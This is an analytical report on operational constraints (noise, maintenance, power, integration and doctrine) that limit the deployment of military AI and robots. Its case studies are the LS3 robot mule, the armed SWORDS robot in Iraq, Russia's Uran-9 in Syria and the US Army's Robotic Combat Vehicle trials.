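# Noise, Maintenance, Power, Integration and Doctrine as Limits on Military AI Deployment

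## What counts as an operational constraint, and how to tell whether one decided a programme

Military AI is software that does part of a soldier's, sailor's or analyst's work, such as steering a vehicle, recognising a target in a video or sorting intelligence reports. Much of it goes into uncrewed vehicles, vessels and aircraft. Many of these machines did in trials what their designers had promised, but then went into storage or reached the troops late, in small numbers, or for a smaller job than planned. The reasons on record are often mundane. The US Marines, for instance, turned down a four-legged pack robot because its engine was loud enough to give away a patrol.

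The recorded reason for cancelling a programme may not be the decisive one. If a machine was both loud and clumsy, it is hard to say whether a quieter engine or better software would have saved it.

The question has become pressing because the Pentagon is trying to deploy AI faster. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the current administration's name for the Department of Defense, ordered the US military to become an "AI-first" force and told its AI office to get the newest models to troops within 30 days of public release. The "blockers" the memo aims to remove are mostly administrative (data sharing, security approvals, testing and certification, contracting, hiring). If engines, batteries and missing ship fittings stop more programmes than paperwork does, removing these blockers will achieve less than the department expects.

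### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without a person controlling each step. It comes in degrees. Under remote control, a person operates the machine from somewhere else, usually over a radio link. Under supervised autonomy, the machine performs the task while a person watches and can step in. Under full autonomy, it performs the task with nobody watching. The same vehicle can have different degrees of autonomy for different tasks. For example, it may drive itself down a road while an operator controls every shot.

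The official American definitions are narrower, because they cover only weapons and depend on who chooses the target. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapon systems, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised" if its design lets an operator step in and stop an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and rank candidates by itself. These definitions do not cover a cargo robot that crosses a forest alone, even though it is highly autonomous.

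Armed forces often use a machine with less autonomy than it is capable of. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The Altius can carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still had to approve or abort each attack. Anyone who judged the software by its use in the field would underrate it. However, the article adds that such restrictions often result from remaining technical weaknesses, so a cautious rule doesn't prove that the software is capable.

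### From demonstration to adoption

Capability is what the AI or autonomy software can do in a test, whether or not a unit can use it in the field. A demonstration shows capability, often with the maker's engineers standing by. Fielding means delivering the system to ordinary units for regular use. The Pentagon's directive likewise distinguishes operational use from "testing, exercises, or experiments". Adoption, if it follows, means that units use the system regularly and have changed their work to suit it.

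Commanders at headquarters can easily miss the gap between fielding a system and adopting it. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) argues that leaders can order new weapons into units but cannot order their effective use. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes a warship captain who delayed installing an AI-based software update during the US Navy's 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthi militants because the captain was unsure about using the AI in combat. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training. That may be right, but the story comes from one unnamed defence official and doesn't establish whether the captain had good reason to doubt the software.

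### The five constraints

An operational constraint is a limit on use that comes from noise, maintenance, power, integration or doctrine, not from the quality of the AI. Military testers have long called a similar idea operational suitability. The official definition, which the National Academies quote in a study of defence testing, is how satisfactorily a force can put a system into field use, given its reliability, transportability, ease of maintenance, demands on manpower and supplies, and other factors. Testers judge suitability separately from effectiveness because a system that always hits its target but is rarely available to fire does not support the mission, according to OPTEVFOR's *Operational Suitability Evaluation Handbook* (2022), written for the US Navy's operational testers.

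Noise matters when a machine's sound reveals its position to an enemy or keeps soldiers from hearing one another. A machine can do its job well and still be too loud to use where soldiers need to stay hidden.

Maintenance covers breakdowns, spare parts and the people who make repairs. A breakdown matters more when nobody is there to fix it, so a printer that jams once a day is a nuisance in a staffed office but useless in an empty building after the first jam. Engineers measure reliability by the mean time between failures, a machine's average running time between breakdowns. Failures in supporting equipment matter too. A representative of an American defence company told Steckler that the catapults used to launch medium and larger drones in Ukraine break after roughly twenty launches. Without a catapult, these drones can't take off, however good their software is.

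Power is the energy a machine can carry or draw, which limits how long it can run. It is the hardest of the five constraints to separate from the limits of the AI itself, because a small drone's battery has to feed its computer as well as its motors, and that restricts the software it can run. According to Steckler, the best object-recognition models on such small onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. When a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank for that reason, "weak AI" and "too little power" describe the same fault.

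Integration means making a system work with the vehicles, ships, networks, data and other weapons around it. Many uncrewed systems have to fit a host platform, the ship, submarine, vehicle or aircraft that carries, launches and recovers them, and even a small mismatch can make them unusable. The fit is organisational as well as physical. A glossary from the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (2017), includes procedures, organisations and the exchange of data in its definition of interoperability.

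Doctrine is a military's agreed teaching on how its forces fight and what each kind of unit and equipment is for. If doctrine doesn't change when an AI system arrives, the system is likely to go unused. The Department of War went beyond paperwork on this in January, when it told every service chief and combatant commander to appoint an AI integration lead within 30 days. The leads are to develop AI systems alongside the ways of fighting that use them.

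Many obstacles fall outside these five. Steckler sorts the barriers to military AI into eight groups, including political resistance, thin manufacturing capacity, slow purchasing rules and human oversight of lethal force. If Congress cuts a programme to save jobs in another, politics ended it, rather than the AI or an operational constraint. Steckler also puts technical problems first, arguing that nothing else matters until engineers have made an autonomous drone physically possible. That argument is persuasive for small drones that must navigate and make decisions on their own in combat, but less so for a machine that has already done its job in trials.

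### The checklist for new equipment

The US military has a standard list of what must change when new equipment arrives, called DOTMLPF-P, for doctrine, organisation, training, materiel, leadership and education, personnel, facilities, and policy. Soldier Systems' *DOTMLPF*, a short explainer that draws on the Pentagon's acquisition school, defines doctrine as "the way we fight" and materiel as all the "stuff" that forces need, including spares. To see how much the list covers, suppose an army buys a wheeled robot to carry water and ammunition at night from a road to an infantry platoon five kilometres away.

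| Item | What it covers | A question about the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | How the force fights | Does the platoon carry less because it counts on the robot? |
| Organisation | How units are arranged | Does the robot belong to the platoon or to a supply company? |
| Training | How people learn their tasks | Who practises loading it and freeing it from a ditch? |
| Materiel | Equipment and spares | Where do fuel and new wheels come from? |
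| Leadership and education | How leaders learn to use what they have | Does the lieutenant know when to rely on it? |
| Personnel | Qualified people | Which soldier gives up another job to look after it? |
| Facilities | Buildings, land and utilities | Where does it stand, and who repairs it there? |
| Policy | Laws and standing rules | May it drive on a public road in peacetime? |

Only one of the eight categories, materiel, concerns the equipment itself. The U.S. Space Force's compulsory instruction *Doctrine, Organization, Training, Materiel, Leadership & Education, Personnel, Facilities, and Policy (DOTMLPF-P)* (2026) requires planners to identify and fund the non-hardware needs that come with every new piece of hardware. It warns that a mismatch between organisation and technology can leave a system underused.

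It also shows how long the other seven rows take. For a major purchase, planners must define the training equipment and request money for it at least 48 months before the system's integrated test. They must request the staff three years before that test and have a pilot course ready a year before it. These lead times are far longer than the 30-day deadline for new AI models, though the comparison is a little unfair because the Space Force has quicker tracks. Tactics for software change with each release, and draft tactics for urgent purchases must be ready when the system arrives.

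*The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, an official MHSRS briefing, reports that the Pentagon abolished its old system for setting equipment requirements and put a faster one in place from 15 January 2026. The headings of the old system's checklist still describe what the Pentagon is doing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports plans for a single headquarters over the military's scattered drone efforts, due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, which is a change of organisation. The memo also set a date in early December for directing the services on career fields in robotics, which falls under personnel.

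### Two claims and a test

The claim that operational constraints hold back military AI has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a constraint decided the outcome, so better AI would not have changed it. In the weak version, constraints delayed a system, cut its numbers or changed its job. The weak version is easy to support, because almost every military programme runs late for some reason, and it is compatible with better AI having got the system into use anyway. The strong version needs a test, because it is a claim about what would have happened if the AI had been better.

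The test has two questions. Would the force have adopted the system if its autonomy had been perfect but the constraint had remained? Would it have adopted the system if the constraint had been removed but the autonomy had stayed the same?

The delivery robot described earlier has a petrol engine audible at 400 metres, and on one trip in twenty it gets stuck and a soldier has to walk out and free it. After a month the platoon sends it back. With perfect software and the same engine, it would never get stuck, but the platoon would still send it back because an enemy patrol could hear it coming. With a silent engine and the old software, the platoon would keep it, because one walk in twenty nights is better than carrying the load every night. The noise therefore decided the outcome, and the strong claim holds.

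Now suppose the robot's software also gets it stuck on every other trip. Better AI alone would not have changed the outcome, because the engine would still be too loud. That satisfies half of the strong claim. But a quieter engine alone would not have changed the outcome either, because the robot would still strand the ammunition half the time, so it would be a mistake to blame only the noise. To find the cause, we can ask whether the platoon would keep the robot with both faults fixed. If it would, the noise and the software were each enough for the platoon to reject it. If it would still send the robot back, say because a pickup truck does the job at a tenth of the price, the cause was something else.

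If a robot gets stuck every other night on a front so loud that its engine noise doesn't matter, the AI's limitations decided the programme, because perfect software would have saved it and a silent engine would not.

The answer to both questions can also be yes. For example, the robot's noise may mainly endanger a soldier who has to walk beside it and steer it through the trees. Software good enough to send the robot alone would take the soldier out of danger, and the army can accept the occasional loss of a robot. A silent engine would also make the walk safe. Either change would be enough, so the strong claim fails and only the weak one holds. The first question therefore needs care, because better autonomy sometimes makes a constraint matter less without removing it.

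"Perfect autonomy" must also be defined narrowly, as software that drives, sees and decides as well as any software could with the same machine's wheels and sensors. Such software can run a failing engine gently to keep it going, but it cannot change a fuel pump. Imagining the robot with hands changes the hardware as well as the software, and the assumption then settles the answer to the first question.

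Nobody can rerun a cancelled programme, so the evidence for what decided it is indirect. A remotely controlled version of the machine can help show whether better AI would have saved the programme, since a skilled human driver is a fair stand-in for excellent software. If troops rejected the machine even with a person at the controls, better AI would probably not have helped. The comparison is imperfect, because remote control needs a radio link that an enemy can jam and occupies an operator whom autonomy would free. The best evidence on whether fixing the constraint would have saved the programme is a later model with the constraint fixed and roughly the same software. Officials' stated reasons deserve less weight than either kind of evidence, since an office closing a programme has some motive to name the least embarrassing fault.

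## The robot mule: engine noise and battery weight

The Legged Squad Support System (LS3) was a four-legged robot designed to carry an infantry squad's heavy gear over ground too rough for vehicles. Boston Dynamics developed it for the US Marines and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In trials it walked, followed a leader and carried its load, but the Marines put it into storage in late 2015, mainly blaming its loud petrol engine. The noise was enough to keep LS3 off patrols, but it is much less certain that a silent version would have reached ordinary units.

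### From BigDog to LS3

The robot mule was meant to relieve overloaded troops. Soldiers and Marines on foot can carry more than 100 lb (45 kg) of gear, according to DARPA's programme page, *LS3*. Hsu's *Walking Military Robots Stumble Toward the Future* puts the extreme at 170 lb and quotes an Army medical official who ranked muscle and bone injuries as the Defense Department's top medical problem.

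A cart would be simpler than a walking machine, but wheels and tracks can reach less than half of the Earth's land, as Raibert, Blankespoor and colleagues point out in *BigDog, the Rough-Terrain Quaduped Robot*. Marc Raibert, the founder of Boston Dynamics, had worked on legged robots since 1980. With DARPA money from 2003, the company built BigDog, a 109 kg robot that stood about a metre tall and sounded like a motorcycle. A 15-horsepower two-stroke engine drove a pump that sent high-pressure oil to the cylinders that moved the legs. An onboard computer read about 50 sensors to keep the robot balanced, while a person usually steered it by radio. BigDog once carried 154 kg on flat ground, though 50 kg was more typical.

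BigDog was also fragile at first. Raibert recalled in Motion System Design's *Pet projects go robotic* that the team was happy when the robot first walked for five minutes without stopping or overheating. Later it could walk for more than eight hours. The engineers initially aimed for 20 hours of running between failures.

In early 2010 Boston Dynamics won a $32 million contract to build LS3, a bigger version of BigDog, within 30 months. LS3 had to carry 400 lb (181 kg) for 20 miles (32 km) on a 24-hour mission without refuelling. According to Scientific American's *Robot Pack Mule to Carry Loads for G.I.s on the Move*, it could weigh no more than 570 kg fully loaded and make no more than 70 decibels of noise. Raibert wanted an engine of at least 40 horsepower. So DARPA had considered noise from the beginning, but it wanted a much quieter robot that also needed more than twice BigDog's power.

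LS3 also needed more autonomy than BigDog, because a Marine who has to steer a robot can't watch for the enemy. Its cameras and ladar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, fed software that mapped the ground in three dimensions and picked out obstacles. To follow a leader, the robot tracked two black strips on that person's back, as Filipowicz (2013) describes in *Marines operate robotic "pack mule*. The National Robotics Engineering Center, which built the sensor system, lists three ways of moving:

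- In "leader-follower tight" mode, LS3 kept as closely as possible to the leader's own path and relied on the leader to choose safe ground.
- In "leader-follower corridor" mode, it stayed with the leader but chose its own way around obstacles.
- In "go-to-waypoint" mode, it walked by itself to a map position.

Marines could also drive LS3 with a hand-held controller. Its software was still unreliable in September 2012, when a Marine general admitted that the robot mistook a bush for an impassable obstacle, as Dock (2012) reports in *Marines, DARPA test robot at Myer*. Three months later, DARPA's programme manager told Cronk (2012), in *Robot to Serve as Future Military's 'Pack Mule'*, that the robot could distinguish different kinds of vegetation.

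### The Hawaii trial

LS3's most realistic test came in July 2014, during a large multinational exercise in the Pacific. Five young infantrymen from India Company, 3rd Battalion, 3rd Marine Regiment, ran the robot in a training area in Hawaii. Until then, mostly its engineers had operated it. The Marines named it Cujo and used it to carry water to platoons in places that all-terrain vehicles could hardly reach.

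*Meeting LS3* (Dietz, 2014), the Marines' own account, is fairly favourable. Lance Corporal Brandon Dieckmann, one of the operators, had expected the robot to stumble about but found it "pretty reliable and pretty rugged". He estimated that it could cross 70 to 80 percent of the terrain they covered. It had trouble walking across slopes and sometimes fell. Usually it got up by itself, and when it didn't, one person could roll it upright. The account relies on one operator's estimate from one exercise and doesn't count the falls, but it suggests that a fall delayed the Marines by a minute or two rather than making them lose the load.

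Even so, the Marines used LS3 only for supply and kept it out of tactical work. Dietz attributes this to the loud noise it made while moving and its problems with certain terrain.

Lieutenant Colonel Charles Berry of the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab, which ran the experiment, also said in AFCEA's *U.S. Marines Assess Robotic Systems in Jungle Environment* that maintaining and refueling such machines takes up part of the effort they save. Berry still thought them worth having for moving water, since each Marine needs one to three gallons a day. The same experiment included GUSS, a wheeled robot that could carry about 1,800 lb. Jungle plants sometimes confused its sensors, so the Marines had to drive it by remote control.

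### Shelving and cost

The decision became public in December 2015, and the Marines planned no further experiments. Hsu reports that Kyle Olson, a spokesman for the Warfighting Lab, said the Marines had seen LS3 as "a loud robot that's going to give away their position". According to *Marine Corps Powers Down Robotic Mule* (2015), officials had also struggled to work out how to maintain LS3 in the field and fit it into ordinary patrols. Maintenance and doctrine therefore counted against it as well as noise.

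Published costs range from $2 million to $54 million. The original contract was for $32 million, and DARPA added $9,983,844 in September 2013, according to Vision Systems Design's *DARPA spends $10 million for stronger, stealthier vision-guided military robot*. The two sums make up the $42 million that Stars and Stripes gives as the development cost, although the newspaper calls the robot BigDog. Cronk describes a five-year, $54 million project, which probably also covered trials and other spending outside these two contracts. Dietz's $2 million is far too low for the development and may be the cost of a single robot, but Dietz doesn't explain it. The best figure for LS3's contracted development is $42 million.

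### Why it was hard to make quiet

The 2013 contract paid for an improved LS3 with better reliability, some protection against small-arms fire and "a quiet power supply for stealth operations", according to Washington Technology's *Boston Dynamics wins $10M contract to develop new walking robot* (2013).

As early as BigDog, Raibert and colleagues planned to reduce noise with a custom muffler, a four-stroke engine, an enclosure around the engine and pump, and possibly hybrid power. LS3 got a four-stroke engine. But mufflers and enclosures add weight, and an enclosure also traps heat. Raibert had expected from the outset that cooling the engine and hydraulic oil would be difficult in such a compact machine. Stronger fans would help with cooling but add noise.

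The robot needed a powerful petrol engine because it was required to carry 400 lb, as Darrow (2015) explains in *Why the Marines Don't Want Google's Robot Soldiers in Combat*. A smaller engine would be quieter but couldn't carry that load.

The obvious alternative is a battery. Batteries are quiet but heavy for the energy they hold, and a rough calculation shows how heavy. It rests on these assumptions:

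- The robot walks its 20 miles at 3 miles per hour, which takes 6.7 hours, and uses no energy for the rest of the 24.
- While walking it needs 10 kilowatts on average, about a third of the output of a 40-horsepower engine. That comes to 67 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of mechanical work.
- A small petrol engine turns 20 percent of the fuel's energy into work. An electric motor and its electronics turn 85 percent of the battery's energy into work.
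- The battery stores 0.2 kWh per kilogram, including its casing and wiring.

| | Petrol in a small engine | Lithium-ion battery and electric motor |
|---|---|---|
| Energy stored per kg | 12 kWh | 0.2 kWh |
| Share turned into work | 20% | 85% |
| Usable energy per kg | 2.4 kWh | 0.17 kWh |
| Mass needed for the mission | 28 kg | about 390 kg |

Even after engine losses, a kilogram of petrol does about 14 times as much work as a kilogram of battery. LS3 could weigh up to 570 kg with 181 kg of cargo, which left 389 kg for the robot itself. A battery to replace the petrol would have left no weight for the legs, pump or computers.

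The average power is the least certain of these numbers. If the robot needed only 5 kilowatts, the battery would weigh about 200 kg, still more than the cargo. A better battery, storing 0.3 kWh per kilogram, would weigh about 260 kg at the original 10 kilowatts. Removing the engine and fuel would save some weight, and electric motors in the joints would waste less energy than hydraulics. These savings might make a shorter mission possible, but they are unlikely to be enough for 20 miles with 400 lb aboard.

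A hybrid looks more promising. On the same assumptions, one hour of battery-powered walking requires about 59 kg of battery, or a third of the cargo. The robot could use its engine for most of the route and cover the last three miles quietly. It would then have to run the engine to recharge, so the squad would need a place where it could safely make noise.

### Spot, the electric alternative

Boston Dynamics did build a quiet robot, Spot, which weighed 160 lb (73 kg) and ran on electricity, though hydraulics still moved its legs. Marines tested it at Quantico, Virginia, in September 2015, on hills, in woods and in a mock urban battle, where it entered a building ahead of them to look for enemies. Captain James Pineiro of the Warfighting Lab said it had "exceeded the metrics that we've provided" (Keenan, 2015, *Four-legged robot runs toward potential future with Marine infantry*).

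But Spot could carry only about 40 lb. Replacing one LS3 would have taken ten Spots, each with an operator within 500 metres using a laptop and a video game controller. Ten operators would have taken up most of a Marine squad, which has about 13 people. Spot also lacked LS3's ability to follow a leader and find its own way. Pineiro told Military.com that being "controller-driven" made Spot unsuitable even for reconnaissance, where a small load hardly matters. The Marines put it into storage along with LS3.

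Spot's rejection doesn't show whether the Marines would have accepted a quiet LS3, because Spot could carry only a tenth of LS3's load and had less autonomy. The comparison does show that Boston Dynamics had no machine at the time that was both quiet and strong.

### Was noise really the reason?

Raibert disputed the complaint about noise in an email to the news site Beta Boston, which Hsu quotes. He said that each generation of robots had been 10 to 20 times quieter than the one before, and that LS3 was about as quiet as a car or a Humvee. Other reports support this. In 2012 Popular Science's *Big Dog Is Back* described LS3 as ten times quieter than the earlier prototype, and EEJournal's *DARPA exhibits Alpha Dog's latest upgrades* put it at 70 decibels, the limit in the specification.

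If "ten times quieter" refers to sound power, it means a drop of 10 decibels, which most listeners hear as roughly half as loud. A car is also a poor comparison for a patrol on foot. Sound in the open falls by 20 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance. If a microphone one metre from the robot measured the 70 decibels, and the background noise in a wood at night is 30, the robot would fade into the background about 100 metres away. If the microphone stood 7.5 metres away, as in common tests of road vehicles, the distance would be 750 metres. Trees and uneven ground would shorten both distances, but being heard from 100 metres away is enough to spoil an ambush.

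Raibert admitted that the robots were "not as quiet as people and animals", which is the standard a patrol has to meet. By 2012 the engineers had reduced the noise enough for troops near LS3 to talk at reasonable volumes, according to Engadget's *Boston Dynamics shows a quieter, more thoroughbred AlphaDog to DARPA* (2012). If the 70-decibel figure is right, LS3 met its noise requirement but was still too loud for a patrol, so the requirement was too lenient.

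A better objection is that LS3 also failed on terrain, which was a limit of its capability. The programme aimed to build a robot that could go wherever the squad went. A squad whose robot can't cross a fifth or more of the ground has to choose its route to suit the robot or leave its supplies behind. The software, which had to judge the ground and place the feet, surely caused some of these failures, but better software could not have fixed all of them. When Raibert and colleagues listed what BigDog would need for rougher ground, they included stronger legs with a wider range of movement as well as better sensing and planning.

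For patrols, only one question in the previous section's two-question test has a clear answer. Even with perfect software, LS3's engine noise would still have given away the squad's position, so better AI alone would not have put it on patrol. Whether a silent engine would have been enough with the same software is uncertain. The falls were tolerable, but the robot still couldn't have handled some slopes, and the Marines didn't know how to repair it in the field.

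The Marines did, however, accept LS3's noise on supply runs. They might have used it to carry water if its software had been good enough to send it out alone, which weakens the claim that AI made no difference. But where wheeled vehicles could go, one such as GUSS could carry more than four times as much.

Money and ownership may also have contributed. DARPA's contract had run out, and Google, which had bought Boston Dynamics in 2013, wanted to move away from military robots, as Hsu notes. Even a quiet LS3 would have needed a new sponsor and a willing manufacturer.

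### Legged robots in 2026

Military legged robots since LS3 have mostly been smaller electric machines that carry cameras, sensors or weapons instead of a squad's baggage. The US Air Force and the Department of Homeland Security have explored using them for patrols, and the Space Force demonstrated one at Cape Canaveral in 2022. Their advantage over small wheeled robots is that they can climb stairs and move through tunnels. But the US Army's chief roboticist told Defense News that the Army had not fielded any by 2022. Another Army official said endurance, payload and power limited the robots, which is much the same trade-off that LS3 had. The robots cost $50,000 to $150,000 each at the time.

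Battery-powered robots are far from replacing a mule because of their limited endurance. SpotMini, a smaller successor to Spot, ran for at most 90 minutes on a charge, according to Industry Tap. At 3 miles per hour, it would need five charges to cover LS3's 20-mile route, even without a load.

Prices have fallen much faster than endurance has risen. The Chinese company Unitree sells its Go2 robot dog, launched in 2023, for $1,600. A former US defence technology official and three researchers told Martina (2026), in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, that Unitree based its most successful designs on research funded by the US military. Chinese state television has shown another Unitree robot, armed, accompanying troops on an exercise. The footage shows that China's army is trying out such robots, but not how many it has or whether ordinary units use them. A newer Unitree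 model, the AS2-W, has wheels at the ends of its legs, and an armed version appeared in military drills in Mongolia, according to *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026). On smooth ground, rolling uses less energy than walking, and the legs can still step over obstacles.

The US Army is looking again at wheeled robots for heavy loads. The Hunter WOLF, a six-wheeled robot with electric drive, is one of six projects the Army chose for its Infantry Last Tactical Mile effort (Borrás (2026), *Autonomous military 6x6 packs electric drive and go-anywhere grit [video]*). The Pentagon is also starting to follow Ukraine, which uses ground robots widely (Croxton (2026), *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*). In December 2026 the Army announced tests of supply-hauling robots for the Arctic (Peck (2026), *US Army to test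 robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*). Cold will make the battery problem worse, because lithium-ion cells deliver less energy at low temperatures.

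## Armed ground robots in Iraq, Syria and US Army trials: radio links and control crews

A supply robot can travel alongside troops, but armies want an armed robot to go ahead of them so that the enemy fires at a machine first. A soldier farther back still has to drive it and aim its gun by radio. The US Army tried this in Iraq in 2007 with a small robot called SWORDS. Russia tried it in Syria about a decade later with the tank-like Uran-9, and the US Army tried again from 2019 to 2025 with the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV). SWORDS stayed behind sandbags in Iraq, and the other two could not get far from the soldiers controlling them.

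### SWORDS in Iraq

SWORDS was a light machine gun mounted on a Talon, a small tracked robot that bomb-disposal teams already used. It had no AI. A soldier at a terminal drove the robot and aimed and fired the gun.

In January 2005 the Army planned to send 18 of the armed robots to Iraq that spring, years ahead of the larger Future Combat Systems vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. Shay (2010) writes in *Pandora's Box*, a paper for the Naval War College, that only three went, and not until June 2007. Newser reported that the programme manager told Wired that year that the robots had not fired yet but soon would. Shay quotes a later statement by an Army robotics official that troops had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty and had not fired them in combat.

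Senior officers had ordered the robots to stay in fixed positions. In *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, Robert Quinn of Foster-Miller, which made them, asked Magnuson, "why not just put it on a tripod?"

The officers were worried because the robots had moved without a command, an episode that soon attracted rumours. In April 2008 Popular Mechanics reported that the Army had pulled SWORDS off the battlefield after a gun swung round by itself. That was wrong. Kevin Fahey, the Army official whose remarks had started the story, told Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) that the robots were still deployed. A company spokesperson described three uncommanded movements, all before the robot passed its safety certification in 2006:

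- A wire came loose, and the engineers then added a spare wire to every circuit.
- A soldered joint broke, and the engineers then double-soldered the connections.
- In a test, a robot stood on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours until its motor overheated and shut off, and it slid downhill.

This list comes from the manufacturer and may be incomplete. A decade later, in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, Magnuson described a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the deployment, at which a robot's chassis moved by itself. If the date is right, this was a fourth incident and happened after the certification. Fahey, however, had described the turret moving. The accounts agree that robots moved without commands, and Fahey said that no gun had ever fired by itself.

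The Army authorised 80 more robots, but its acquisition office never asked for the money. Fahey told a conference that "everybody lost confidence" in SWORDS, and blamed an urgent request from the field that had rushed the engineering. Quinn also complained of a vicious circle in which the Army had no tactics for armed ground robots and couldn't work any out until it had enough robots to train with.

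Better AI would not have broken that circle or fixed the loose wiring. Officers who distrusted a gun under a soldier's control would probably not have trusted an autonomous one. SWORDS also had weaknesses that more careful wiring would not have fixed. A child with a baseball bat could have beaten it, according to *Gun-toting robots*, another article from the time. Shay explains that concrete and steel in a town weaken the radio signal so much that the operator of such a robot has to stay within a few dozen yards. Each robot also occupied one soldier, so the Army saved no labour.

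MAARS, the successor to SWORDS, had a heavier machine gun and four grenade launchers. At Fort Benning in 2010 it drove into a mock village and laid down covering fire as planned. But Marines who tried it later found it too small to ram a door open and too big for tight corridors. Magnuson wrote that almost a decade after SWORDS reached Iraq, the US military had no armed ground robots in its inventory.

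### Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 is the size of a small tank and carries a 30 mm gun and anti-tank missiles. Russia sent it to Syria in May 2017, according to Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran 9 tank robot in Syria* (2018). Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* reports that Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, told a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018 that the Uran-9 could not perform its assigned tasks. The known figures on its performance come from this one talk, so the many later articles that repeat them are not independent confirmation.

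| | Promised or expected | Reported from Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Control range | About 2,800 to 3,000 m | 300 to 500 m among low buildings |
| Radio link | Continuous control | 17 losses of up to a minute, two of up to an hour and a half |
| Running gear | Able to stay in the field | Faulty rollers and suspension springs, frequent repairs |
| Gun and sights | Able to track and hit distant targets | Problems firing the 30 mm gun, no firing on the move |

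Task & Purpose gives the promised range as 2,800 metres, and SOFREP gives it as three kilometres. For the range achieved, The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* gives a slightly lower upper limit, 400 metres instead of 500. Army Recognition gives only 33 to 54 metres, which is probably a mistake. 300 to 500 metres is 328 to 547 yards, so someone seems to have dropped a digit and confused yards with metres.

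Army Recognition reported the gun faults. To fire on the move, a tank has to hold its gun and sights steady while the hull pitches, so the Uran-9's stabilisation was probably inadequate. According to Army Technology, its sensors could supposedly detect and track targets 6 km away by day, but that is less useful if the vehicle has to stop to shoot.

Other Russians gave a more positive account. The National Interest's *Russia Confirms a Revolutionary New Tank Was Sent to Syria* reports that the defence ministry called the vehicle "well proven" in Syria. According to Wikipedia's *Uran-9*, an industry source also praised its performance, but added that engineers were working on its range, response time and data bandwidth. The critical account is more believable because those weaknesses are consistent with it and Anisimov had no obvious motive to disparage the ministry's own vehicle. Russia still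 took the Uran-9 into service in January 2019.

### Soldiers and robots in the RCV trials

The US Army wanted the RCV to scout ahead of crewed armoured vehicles and guard their flanks. The Army first planned three sizes, of up to 30 tons, and later settled on one design, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025).

Soldiers first tried the idea at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, using old M113 troop carriers converted to remote control. Breaking Defense's *Robots & Puddles* (2020) reports that they learned the controls in only about half an hour. But driving from a screen was hard. The operators couldn't feel the vehicle tilt or sink into sand, and they heard nothing because nobody had thought to fit a microphone. The software could steer around rocks and logs but could not tell a shallow puddle from a deep hole. The target-spotting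 software worked well only while the robot stood still.

Each robot needed two soldiers, one to drive and one to handle the gun and sensors. The Army aimed for one soldier per 12 robots by 2035. Published accounts of later trials show no progress towards that goal: Aliotta's *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* (2022), Breaking Defense's *Army looks to limit early Robotic Combat Vehicle missions to keep soldiers* (2024) and Lacdan's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (2024).

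| Trial | Robots | Control vehicles | Robots per control vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Carson, summer 2020 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Fort Hood, summer 2022 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Fort Irwin, early 2024 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cavalry exercise, July 2024 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Fort Irwin, September 2024 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |

According to Soldier Systems, each control vehicle at Fort Carson held six soldiers, which works out to three per robot. At Fort Irwin in early 2024, five soldiers ran two robots, with four operators working in pairs and a driver for the control vehicle. The cavalry platoon added its third vehicle that September because two were too few to run the robots effectively and talk on several radio networks.

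The radio range barely improved either. In 2020 soldiers could control a robot from up to 2,000 metres away in open country, but dense forest cut the distance. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the Army's work on new combat vehicles, called the distance "a physics problem" and hoped that better radios and relay drones would help. AFCEA's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster* reports that a range of up to two kilometres seemed short to Coffman at first, but he came to see it as useful because the platoons of a company generally don't spread out over five kilometres. In 2021 engineers tested radios on moving vehicles in towns, open ground and woods, under simulated jamming. *Army engineers field-test robotic combat vehicle communications* (Douglas, 2021) reports that directional antennas helped.

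Yet in 2024 the soldiers still had to stay within 1,000 to 2,000 metres of the robots in the open, and within as little as 500 metres among trees or buildings. Brigadier General Geoffrey Norman, Coffman's successor, told Breaking Defense that at those distances the control vehicles were "very vulnerable" to enemy cannon and anti-tank missiles. The Army began looking for easier jobs for the first robots, such as laying smoke. People in industry suggested using them to clear mines, or to wait with an anti-tank missile two kilometres in front of a fixed position.

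### Why a short link takes more people

The crew of a Predator drone can sit in Nevada while it flies over Pakistan, because the aircraft has few obstacles to hit and can see them from far off. A ground robot may meet a wall at the next corner. According to Shay, a signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach the operator through a satellite in high orbit, and the reply takes another quarter. In that half second, the robot covers 18 inches (46 cm) at a slow walking pace and would cover about 4.5 metres at 20 mph (32 km/h).

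A direct radio link avoids most of this delay, but near the ground, trees, hills and walls weaken the signal. A weaker signal carries less data, and driving requires continuous, good video, so the operators have to follow the robot.

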